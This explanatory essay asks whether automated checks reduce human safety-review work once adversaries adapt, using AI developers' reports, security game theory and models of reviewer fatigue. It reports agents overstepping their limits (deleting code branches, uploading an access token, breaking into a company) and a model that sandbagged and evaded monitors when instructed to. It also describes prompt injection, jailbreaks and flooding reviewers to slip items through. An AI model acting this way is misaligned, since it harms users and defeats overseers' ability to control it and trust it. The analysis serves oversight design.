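# Automated tools and the need for human reviewers in AI safety review when adversaries adapt

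## What safety reviewers do and how the need for them is counted

Safety review of an AI system means judging whether something the system wrote or did was acceptable, then acting on that judgement, for example by letting it stand, stopping it, closing an account or correcting a test result. AI developers, online platforms and corporate security teams used to give this work to people, but now give much of it to automated checks. An automated check is any program or model that judges an output, action, post, alert or report without a person. Classifiers, which sort items into categories such as harmful and harmless, are a common kind. Reviewers are the people who judge items that a check has flagged, sampled or been unable to decide. When a check passes an item to a reviewer, that is called an escalation.

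If harmful items kept arriving in the same form and number, a good check would leave less work for human reviewers. But adaptive adversaries, people or systems that change their behaviour in response to the check, can undo part of this gain or create new work for reviewers.

### What reviewers look at

Model outputs are the most familiar material that safety reviewers examine. Gizmodo reports that when OpenAI's systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to harm someone else, the company sends the conversation to a human reviewer, who can report the user to the police if the threat looks imminent.

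Reviewers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, judge actions as well as text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command itself was not improper, so a reviewer would have had to know whose job it was to recognize the mistake.

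Reviewers also check evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models. A language model (an LLM judge) often grades these tests, and someone has to check whether the score measures what it appears to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, gives a small example in its change log. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

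Incident investigations come last and take the longest. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. The investigator has to find the cause. Anthropic distinguishes between an agent that was overeager to help, one that misjudged how far its action would reach, one that was hijacked by instructions someone else had planted, and one that was pursuing a goal of its own. It attributed the logged cases to overeagerness. One reason to distrust review totals is that an investigation like this and a yes-or-no verdict on a chat message each count as "a review".

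### One item, from check to appeal

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run at once on a chatbot conversation, each checking for one type of harm. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes a scoring step that can follow classification. The score reflects how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the conduct looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to break its rules) raise the score. Flagged material then goes to a further review, which helps confirm the system's analysis and informs the decision about the customer. Some customers can apply for modified monitoring, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when this removes human review.

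Users banned by Anthropic can log in with the closed account and fill in an appeal form, after which the company's Safeguards team can investigate further. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans between January and June 2026. Roughly one in ten appeals succeeded, but this is not the error rate of the bans, because most banned users never appealed and those who did were not a random sample. The figures also don't show how many people handled the appeals or how much of the handling Anthropic automated.

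An agent's actions are reviewed differently because they may be finished before anyone looks. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for software developers in which a monitor examines an agent's reasoning and actions after some delay. The monitor can stop the conversation, but this does not undo what the agent has already done. The user or operator then compares the agent's actions with the intended work. According to OpenAI, a flag means only that the actions need review, and the monitor can both miss problems and flag legitimate work.

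### Who adapts

Users who want forbidden output can try again. OpenAI tests for this with attackers that respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This standard is hard to meet because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row (0.99 to the power of 100), and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. But repeated attempts can be detected, and OpenAI warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds and later cuts off their access.

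In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text into a web page, file or message that an agent will read, to divert the agent from its user's task. The user is then the victim, and a reviewer who opens the log finds an innocent customer's agent doing something harmful. The person who planted the text may not have an account that the reviewer could close.

Other adversaries can target the reviewer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. This happens when agents produce more activity than people can examine and review becomes a reflex. They are describing ordinary volume, but an adversary could cause the same overload on purpose by flooding the queue to get one bad item through.

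The last adversary is the model under test. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for a model that reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result means. In adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI had instructed it to evade them, so the tests show what it can do rather than what it usually does. The same document reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which makes the drop in flags weaker evidence of better behaviour.

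### Counting errors

Anthropic's coding agent includes an automated check that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents to measure how often it blocked actions needlessly, and separately on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages and rounded to whole actions.

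| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 43 of 52, or 83%. The miss rate is the remaining 17%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags, here 40 of 10,000, or 0.4%.

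The table doesn't give the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, because Anthropic gathered the data for the two rows separately. A reviewer's daily work depends on the base rate more than on anything else. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million actions, the check would block 83 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks would be false alarms. If one action in 100 were harmful, about two thirds of the blocks would be correct, even with the same error rates. An attacker can raise the base rate by sending more harmful items or raise the miss rate by finding a way past the check, and a determined attacker does both.

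Developers can also trade one error for the other, which changes how many reviewers they need. The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, and it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. People reviewing the first stage's flags would have had about twenty times as much to read as people reviewing only those left after the second.

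### Four measures of need

"Fewer reviewers" can refer to the number of people employed, the hours they work, the human decisions made per item, or the harm that gets through. These measures can move in opposite directions, so people can use the same figures to argue that the need for reviewers rose or fell. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. A year later, the number of appeals had risen elevenfold, but bans had grown faster, so appeals per hundred bans fell from 5.1 to 3.5. If a person decided every appeal, human decisions per ban fell by about a third, while the hours spent on appeals rose elevenfold unless each one took less time.

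The share of appeals that succeeded also changed. It was near 3% in both halves of 2025, then rose to almost 11%. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. More mistaken bans could have caused the later rise, as could a more generous or more careful appeals process.

Headcount attracts the most attention, as with Meta's replacement of moderators, but it is probably the easiest of the four to misread because work can move from one employer's payroll to another's. OpenAI suggests that its business customers set up a way for "somebody" to review what a stopped agent did, and that person is not on OpenAI's staff. The programmer who approves a coding agent's commands isn't either, and employment figures don't count these unpaid reviewers.

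Harm that gets through review matters most and is hardest to observe. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is a formality. The number of completed reviews is the same in both cases, but a seeded-error test can tell them apart. The organisation places known bad items in the queue and measures how many its reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests. For past cases whose right answer is not known in advance, they recommend first having people judge the cases with enough time and resources, then comparing those verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal load. Even when reviewers do well on these tests, the amount of harm that gets through also depends on volume. If a check halves the miss rate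 while the number of harmful items triples, 50% more harm gets through.

### Compared with what

Anthropic writes that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement over running an agent with no approvals, but arguably worse than having a person carefully examine every command.

The most demanding baseline is for reviewers to read everything carefully, which few organisations could do at the scale of a large AI service. Spending one minute on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year would take 190,000 hours, or about 190 people working full time for those six months. This estimate does not include any time for reading conversations that did not lead to a ban.

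It is usually fairer to compare a tool with the practice that came before it, which is often poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The sessions without prompts are stronger evidence of poor review. A high approval rate proves little alone, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands if one in 10,000 were harmful.

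Some automated checks cover conversations that no reviewer was reading. OpenAI uses AI judges to examine millions of conversations for misbehaviour by its models, and users appear to have missed some of what the judges find. Checks of this kind don't replace reviewers. They may well create work for them, because a person could now be asked to confirm each finding or fix the problem.

### The two positions

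Some argue that automated checks now outperform tired people and free them for the hard cases. Their best-known evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the company's check blocked 89% of the same commands. If people do that badly, proponents argue, asking them to approve everything wastes their attention and protects nobody. They would let policy settle low-risk, reversible actions and keep reviewers for irreversible or novel ones, a division that Reid and colleagues also recommend. This should also ease approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working in their own code and had little to lose. The programmer Simon Willison observed that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic still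 advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The other side holds that adversaries, appeals and upkeep bring back human work, often in a more skilled form. Anthropic's own account gives this view some support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks red-teaming the check, that is, attacking it with permission to find its failures. Anthropic's engineers strengthened the check and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had held back. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A count of approvals includes none of this labour, and new attackers will start from the repaired version. OpenAI added other human duties after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its internal monitoring now pages people who can stop a workload, which requires staff on call with the authority and knowledge to do so. Reid and colleagues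 would go further and set a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which an organisation must slow its agents down, pause some of them or add reviewers. None of this shows that total hours have risen, and a few expensive specialists may still cost less than the many approvals they replace.

Both positions can be right if the first is about decisions per item and the second about hours or skill. They conflict over how much work each round of adaptation requires and how often a new round comes. One repair to a widely used check protects everyone who relies on it, so the work of making it is spread over millions of actions, but an attack that defeats the check works everywhere that check is used until somebody notices.

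## Staffing arithmetic when attackers adapt

Whether an automated check saves labour depends on how much human work remains once it is running. For one day, that work is:

hours = (flagged items × minutes per item ÷ 60) + audit samples + appeals + upkeep

Dividing by the hours one reviewer works gives the number of people needed.

Flagged items include both the harmful items that the check catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. For N items a day, a base rate b, recall r and a false-positive rate f, their number is:

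flagged items = N × (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When harm is rare, the second product is usually much larger than the first, so the queue's length depends mainly on f and the volume of ordinary traffic.

Audit samples are items the check let through that people read anyway to find out what it misses. Upkeep covers red-teaming, relabelling examples so that engineers can retrain the check, and rewriting policy when a new kind of harm appears. The amount of upkeep depends on how often attackers find something new, and hardly at all on N.

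### A worked example

The figures here are hypothetical. A service handles 1,000,000 items a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Each review takes 3 minutes and a reviewer reads for 6 hours a day, so one person reviews 120 items a day. For simplicity, reviewers never make mistakes.

| | Items read per day | Reviewers | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 0 |
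| People read a random 1% | 10,000 | 83 | 990 |
| Check with 95% recall, 1% false positives | 10,940 | 91 | 50 |
| Attackers cut recall to 60% | 10,590 | 88 | 400 |
| Operator restores 95% recall at 5% false positives | 50,900 | 424 | 50 |

Compared with reading everything, using the check requires over 8,000 fewer reviewers but misses 50 harmful items a day. If attackers adapt so that recall falls to 60% and the operator changes nothing, the number of missed items rises eightfold, to 400 a day. The queue shrinks by the 350 additional items missed, so three fewer reviewers are needed. A manager who watched only the queue would see slightly less work and would not see the increase in missed harm.

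Suppose the operator restores recall by making the check flag more items, and the false positive rate rises to 5%. The operator then needs 336 more reviewers than if it had left the check alone. They catch 350 more harmful items a day, about one each, and spend nearly all their time on harmless items.

If an operator cannot hire and its 91 reviewers read the longer queue in random order, they will reach about a fifth of it and find about 204 harmful items. They would have found 600 if the operator had left the threshold alone, even with the weakened check. Reading the most suspicious flags first would put the operator roughly back where it was before the change.

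The table covers only the first term of the formula. Audits take a lot of reviewer time because missed items are rare. After the attack, about one unflagged item in 2,470 is harmful. Ten auditors who together read 1,200 unflagged items a day would find a harmful one about every two days, compared with one every 16 or 17 days before the attack. They would probably need about a week to be confident that something had changed, and in that week some 2,450 additional harmful items would get through. If engineers then wanted 500 missed items to retrain the check, finding them by random reading would take more than 10,000 reviewer-days, so they would have to rely on red-teaming and user reports instead.

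The number of appeals depends on whether a person or the check itself acts on a flag. If the check blocks items automatically, nobody has to read the flags, but staff still have to handle appeals. At Anthropic's latest rate of 3.5 appeals per hundred bans and 10 minutes per appeal, the original check would need 11 people to handle appeals and the stricter one about 50. This arrangement needs the fewest staff, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless items a day with the original check, or 50,000 with the stricter one, and most of them stay blocked because few people appeal.

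If each repair takes specialists 400 hours, one repair a month occupies about three people, and one a week occupies about 13. Thirteen specialists is a small number compared with 424 reviewers but not compared with 91, and specialists usually cost more than reviewers.

### When a check adds work

Few operators read everything before they automate. If people used to read a share s of all items, the check reduces their reading only if the share it flags, b × r + (1 − b) × f, is less than s. The check in the example flags 1.094% of items, so an operator that had been reading a 1% sample would need 91 reviewers instead of 83, even before any attacker had adapted. Its reviewers would find 950 harmful items a day, up from 10.

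An operator that had 417 reviewers reading 5% of its traffic would at first need 326 fewer. Restoring recall after the attack would raise the number needed to 424, eliminating the saving. If nobody was reading traffic before, s is zero and every flag that people follow up is new work.

The review time per item can also change. If an automated check settles the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones. If those take 6 minutes each, the work requires 182 reviewers instead of 91.

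Automation therefore lowers demand for reviewers most reliably where people used to read a large share of items and the check rarely flags harmless ones. It raises demand where people used to read few items, or where the operator restores lost recall by accepting more false positives. The tool can still be useful when demand rises, because each reviewer finds harmful items faster. A reviewer reading at random finds about one harmful item every eight days. The same reviewer finds about ten a day with the original check and about two a day with the more sensitive one.

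### Games between a check and an attacker

The example holds the number of attacks fixed. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) criticises managers for planning security budgets this way, because hackers adjust their strategy to what a firm spends. It recommends game theory, which models situations where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

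*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the evidence in a message and flags it if the total passes a threshold. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each message that gets through, but every change made to disguise a message has a cost. The spammer's best plan is to find the least costly set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the message would earn. The filter's owner can improve the filter by doing the same calculation in reverse, so that it estimates how likely each innocent-looking message is to be disguised spam and counts that as evidence.

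They tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages at first, and all 481 once the simulated spammer had adapted. The improved filter missed 93. It also flagged no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had flagged two. Against another type of disguise, the recovery was only partial: the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved filter missed 164.

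This result counts against the last row of the table, where restoring recall multiplied the false positives by five. False positives can even fall, because when a spammer disguises nearly everything, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. But the experiment helped the defender a great deal, since each side knew the other's costs and payoffs and the spammer was still planning against the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let one version of the game run for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels as the same pieces of evidence lost and regained their value. They concluded that such classifiers "will always require regular human intervention" and hoped to make that work easier, for example by letting people add new kinds of evidence between rounds.

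Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier. But they also showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple (linear) classifier to construct attacks, and demonstrated this on spam data. Their objection makes the 2004 numbers less realistic, but keeping a classifier secret may only delay attackers without removing the need for upkeep.

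Inspection games deal with a different choice, how often to check when checking everyone costs too much. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through the case of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If inspectors never checked, nobody would buy a ticket. But if nobody bought a ticket, every check would bring in a fine and inspectors would check everyone. Then everyone would pay, the checks would earn nothing, and inspectors would stop. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides end up choosing at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching:

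- A passenger is indifferent when the fare equals the chance of a check times the fine. Inspectors should therefore check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine.
- The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the share of cheats times the fine. The share of cheats is therefore the cost of a check divided by the fine.

If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50 (again illustrative figures), inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers cheat. If a tool cuts the cost of a check to €0.15, inspectors still check 5%, but only 0.25% cheat. Cheaper checks reduce cheating but don't change the share of passengers checked, so total labour falls only as much as the labour per check does.

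According to Avenhaus, the figures for Munich roughly fitted the formula for how often to check. The fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus explains this partly by saying that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

As the fine shrinks towards the fare, the rate of checking needed to deter fare-dodgers rises towards 100%. An attacker who can replace a closed account for almost nothing faces almost no fine, and someone who writes a prompt injection may face none. Reviewing a sample cannot deter such people, so the operator has to stop their attacks one by one.

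Avenhaus also models arms control, where an inspection can miss a violation. A state obeys the treaty if the miss rate is below 1 ÷ (1 + gain ÷ penalty), where the gain is from an undetected violation. In the worked example, this means a miss rate of 5% deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty, but a miss rate of 40% deters only those whose gain is less than 1.5 times the penalty. An attack that lowers recall could therefore attract people who were previously deterred and raise the base rate above 0.1%.

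An inspector facing a perfectly honest state would find only false alarms and would be tempted to stop inspecting, and the state could then cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses one way to avoid this, called "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. An audit sample that has found nothing for months is similarly tempting to cut from a budget, even though its existence may be part of the reason there is nothing to find.

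### When a detector makes things worse

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, added an imperfect automated detector to a game of this kind and compared a firm with both the detector and human investigators to a firm with only the investigators. Attackers give up once investigators look into a large enough share of attacks, and that share depends on the attackers' gain and the penalty.

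Suppose investigators must examine 70% of attacks. Without a detector, they have to examine 70% of all items. With a detector that has 95% recall, they only need to examine 74% of the flagged items. If recall falls to 60%, examining every flagged item covers only 60% of attacks, so they also have to examine a quarter of the unflagged items to reach 70%. At the traffic level in the worked example, this drop in recall would raise staffing from about 67 people to about 2,150, which few firms could pay for. These figures come from applying the model's formulas to invented numbers.

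In most of the cases that Cavusoglu and colleagues examined, the detector reduced the firm's losses or made no difference. In some, it increased both hacking and losses. This can happen when recall is too low for the flags alone to deter attackers. Unflagged items look safer than average, so the firm has less reason to examine them, and hackers can attack more before examining those items becomes worthwhile.

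*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* gives the general condition that a detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. A firm that configures its detector optimally is never worse off for having one. But the best configuration changes when attackers adapt, so someone has to keep finding it, and that work counts as upkeep.

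### Rare attacks and false alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed attacks do. He imagined a small computer network that has one security officer and produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each affect about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

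Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a third of its alarms were false. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, which one officer might just have time to read. He worried that the officer would stop believing them. He based this on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff.

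He then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. Several produced ten to a thousand times too many false alarms, while the best came close to meeting the standard.

In the worked example, 8.7% of the original check's flags are correct. After the operator restores recall, this falls to 1.9%, about the level at which Axelsson expected that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The 424 reviewers would therefore have to read attentively even though 98 of every 100 flags were harmless.

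Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records while intrusions are unlikely to increase as fast. If harmless traffic in the example doubled and the number of attacks stayed the same, the original check would need 174 reviewers instead of 91 and would catch no more harm.

An operator doesn't have to act on every alarm at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts that responding to every signal is expensive and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting could give the operator more evidence. One flag from the original check means an 8.7% chance that a user is an attacker, and a second flag would raise this to 90% if its errors were independent of the first. However, two flags from the same check are rarely independent, and waiting does not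 help against someone who needs only one successful attempt.

Another reply is to put more effort into false alarms. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, want researchers to analyse them as thoroughly as correct detections. This would add to upkeep, but it could soon save more work than it adds. In the worked example, cutting false positives from 1% to 0.5% would free about 42 reviewers. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that firms that benefit from a detector gain more from a small reduction in false alarms than from an equal improvement in detection.

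Axelsson was cautious about his conclusion because he had assumed the base rate without measuring it and had treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He thought it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never reach his standard as to show that they could.

### Limiting what comes in

If sending an item takes almost no effort and reviewing it takes a person's time, senders can overwhelm reviewers, even unintentionally, without defeating a check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, concludes that institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals must limit how much they accept for review.

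His argument starts from the constraint that the review load, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds roughly the same number of people each year, it will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there was at first. At 30% annual growth, with no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, and a limit on submissions does that directly.

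Naito therefore proposes a cap on the review time spent in each period. A score based on countable features, such as the number of claims in a patent application, would identify unusually demanding submissions. Anyone who exceeded the limits could still submit, but they would have to wait, and the institution would have to verify their identity.

Naito offers some evidence that the problem is real. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and trade publications linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But one month of records from one office is weak evidence of long-term growth, and Naito acknowledges that he has not calibrated his model.

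An automated check can remove far more than 95% of the reading. The original check in the worked example removes 98.9%, so by the same formula, traffic growing 30% a year would take about 17 years to bring the reading back to its original level. The stricter check used after attackers adapt removes 94.9%, which shortens that time by nearly six years, to about 11. Seventeen years may be long enough for other solutions to appear, but if traffic grew tenfold each year, the original check would offset the growth for only about two years.

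Naito argues that AI cannot simply verify AI, because where a person is accountable, someone must also check the AI that does the verifying. He is right that this work does not disappear, but it need not grow in proportion to the traffic. A random sample of 1,200 items gives about the same precision whether it comes from a million items or a hundred million. But the estimate goes out of date when adversaries change tactics, so reviewers have to keep sampling.

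Naito also limits the argument to cases where errors do serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation answers for the errors, and anyone may submit. A company that reviews its own AI agents controls how many it runs, so it can slow them down when reviewers fall behind, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A public chat service is open to anyone, but it can let most conversations pass without a person reading them. Public inboxes for vulnerability reports are closer to Naito's case.

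Even there, a cap protects the reviewers better than it protects the people waiting. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage, either the backlog grows without limit or the share admitted falls towards zero. Naito presents his design as a way to delay the overload. In simulations based on assumed values, it did so by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, but this advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on load faded within about six years. By limiting how many items an attacker can submit, a cap also reduces their chances to learn how the check behaves, a benefit that Naito's model leaves out.

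### Who validates automated safety research

AI systems may also be able to do the upkeep. They could do the red-teaming, propose repairs and perhaps design new methods for training safe models. *Automation collapse*, an essay on automating AI safety research, argues that people would still have to establish that the results are safe.

The essay distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, people design the safety method and AI systems fill in the details. In the second, an AI system designs the method and people judge it by experimental results. In the third, people also check the AI system's reasoning and experimental design.

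The argument concerns the arrangement in which people look only at results. Suppose an AI system produces a new training method, and the models trained with it pass every test. To trust the method as much as one designed by people, someone needs a reason to believe that the tests would have exposed a dangerous model. They could get that reason by studying what the AI system did and why it should work, which is the last arrangement. Or they could show in advance that the whole process of AI researcher, experiments and tests is safe, but then people have in effect designed a safety method and left the details to AI, which is the first arrangement. Judging by results alone therefore becomes one of the other arrangements, and either way people have to supply an argument for safety.

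That argument could be hard to make. A long procedure may be unsafe even if each step looks safe. A model may detect a flaw in an argument but be unable to point it out to a human supervisor, and people may make systematic errors that a model could exploit.

Defenders of automation can accept all this and still expect to save a lot of reviewer time. The essay concedes that automation might make progress much faster, and it addresses how much scrutiny the work deserves without estimating the hours required. One careful safety argument could cover thousands of automated experiments. It would add a large fixed number of hours to the workload formula, but for a widely used check the hours per item could be tiny. Adaptation weakens this reply because each new kind of attack may undermine one of the safety argument's assumptions.

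The essay also sets aside the case in which people trust AI systems to know when they are right and so do not check the results, because that would require more capable systems than current automation plans assume. If such trust were justified, much of the human work would disappear, but justifying it would require the same kind of argument.

One commenter raised a different objection, asking why the arrangement in which people check the reasoning doesn't collapse as well. Another pointed out that any test result needs some argument for why it is evidence of safety, and that in simple cases the argument may be trivial. This seems right, and it makes the conclusion a matter of degree. A seeded-error test, for example, needs only a short argument when the errors people make are well known. But each time attackers change what they send, somebody has to judge whether the planted errors still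 resemble the real ones.

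## Models and studies of tired and out-of-practice reviewers

The reviewers in the worked example never made mistakes. Real reviewers tire, and they lose skills that automation no longer lets them practise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how people who supervise automated industrial plants lose skill. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice, but they need more skill than usual because a failure means something unusual is happening. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may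 need the most investment in operator training.

Watching for failures is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect failures, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because they can copy out readings without taking them in.

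Reviewers may also stop judging for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's verdict and to miss what it does not flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts show this bias too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Kasneci and Kasneci cite later studies in which users often accepted wrong advice from AI systems and explanations did not reliably help. If a reviewer agrees with whatever the check concludes, an attacker who gets past the check also gets past the reviewer. But ignoring the check causes problems too. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

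### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how fatigue affects the approval of a coding agent's actions. A language model scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Turan, an independent researcher, tested this system on 125 actions he had labelled himself: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that should be blocked. He chose mostly hard cases, and the system could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one to a person too.

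He then assumed that a reviewer is perfect up to some capacity and gets worse with each further item:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (items read beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per item until it reaches 20% at the 65th item, where it stays.

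| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is less safe because harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later. This result depends both on the reviewer's fatigue and on the check being able to pick out some harmless actions. If the check's scores were random, escalating everything would be safest even with this reviewer, because each extra dangerous action in the queue would have at least a 20% chance of being caught, compared with no chance if it went ahead unread.

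Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the fatigue he assumed. Experiments with real approvers have measured a decline over a session, but he did not fit his curve to any such data. His formula also has no term for rest, and it makes a fresh reviewer perfect, which is too generous.

Still, the formula implies that fatigue could have a large effect. The reviewers in the worked example read 120 items a day. If each had a capacity of 25 and recovered overnight, they would catch about half of the harmful items they read. They would let through about 480 of the 950 harmful items that the original check flags each day, nearly ten times as many as the check misses.

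Turan also simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer with a flood of harmless requests before sending a malicious one. Against a cautious check that escalated 88% of harmless actions, a flood of 50 gave the attacker a 40% chance of success, and larger floods raised this towards 80%. When the check escalated only 26% of harmless actions, the attack never succeeded until the flood reached about 100, but by about 250 the chance was again 80%. Escalating less therefore forces the attacker to send more requests but doesn't stop the attack. The comparison also assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, so it doesn't count the additional dangerous actions that a check that escalates less will let through unread.

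In a separate test of whether reviewers agree about risk, a language model labelled the 125 actions while playing three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The personas agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One labelled 87 actions safe, while another labelled 45 safe. Their disagreement shows that instructions change a model's labels, but it is weak evidence of how much trained people would disagree.

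### Why a better check can weaken its reviewers

Lost skill takes longer to recover from than fatigue, which may pass overnight. Gan and Gan use an economic model to study how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. They define "verification capacity" as the ability to detect a given error without the automated check. Maintaining it costs money because people spend time on training or on work that the check could do faster. The organisation weighs this cost against the harm from missed errors.

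The table gives their simulated results for three checks of increasing quality. In each case the check has worked for a long time and then fails. The organisation notices at once and starts to rebuild its skills.

| Check | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the check works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
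| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would catch 12.6%, so when the strongest check fails, its reviewers are not much better than beginners.

This is because the model adds evidence from people to evidence from the check, and each extra unit of evidence usually catches fewer additional errors than the one before. By the model's formulas, raising staff from the lowest skill level in the illustration to the highest would increase detection from 53% to 87% with the weakest check, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strongest. The second gain is too small to justify the practice required, even though the same improvement in skill would raise detection from 21.5% to 75.0% when the check fails.

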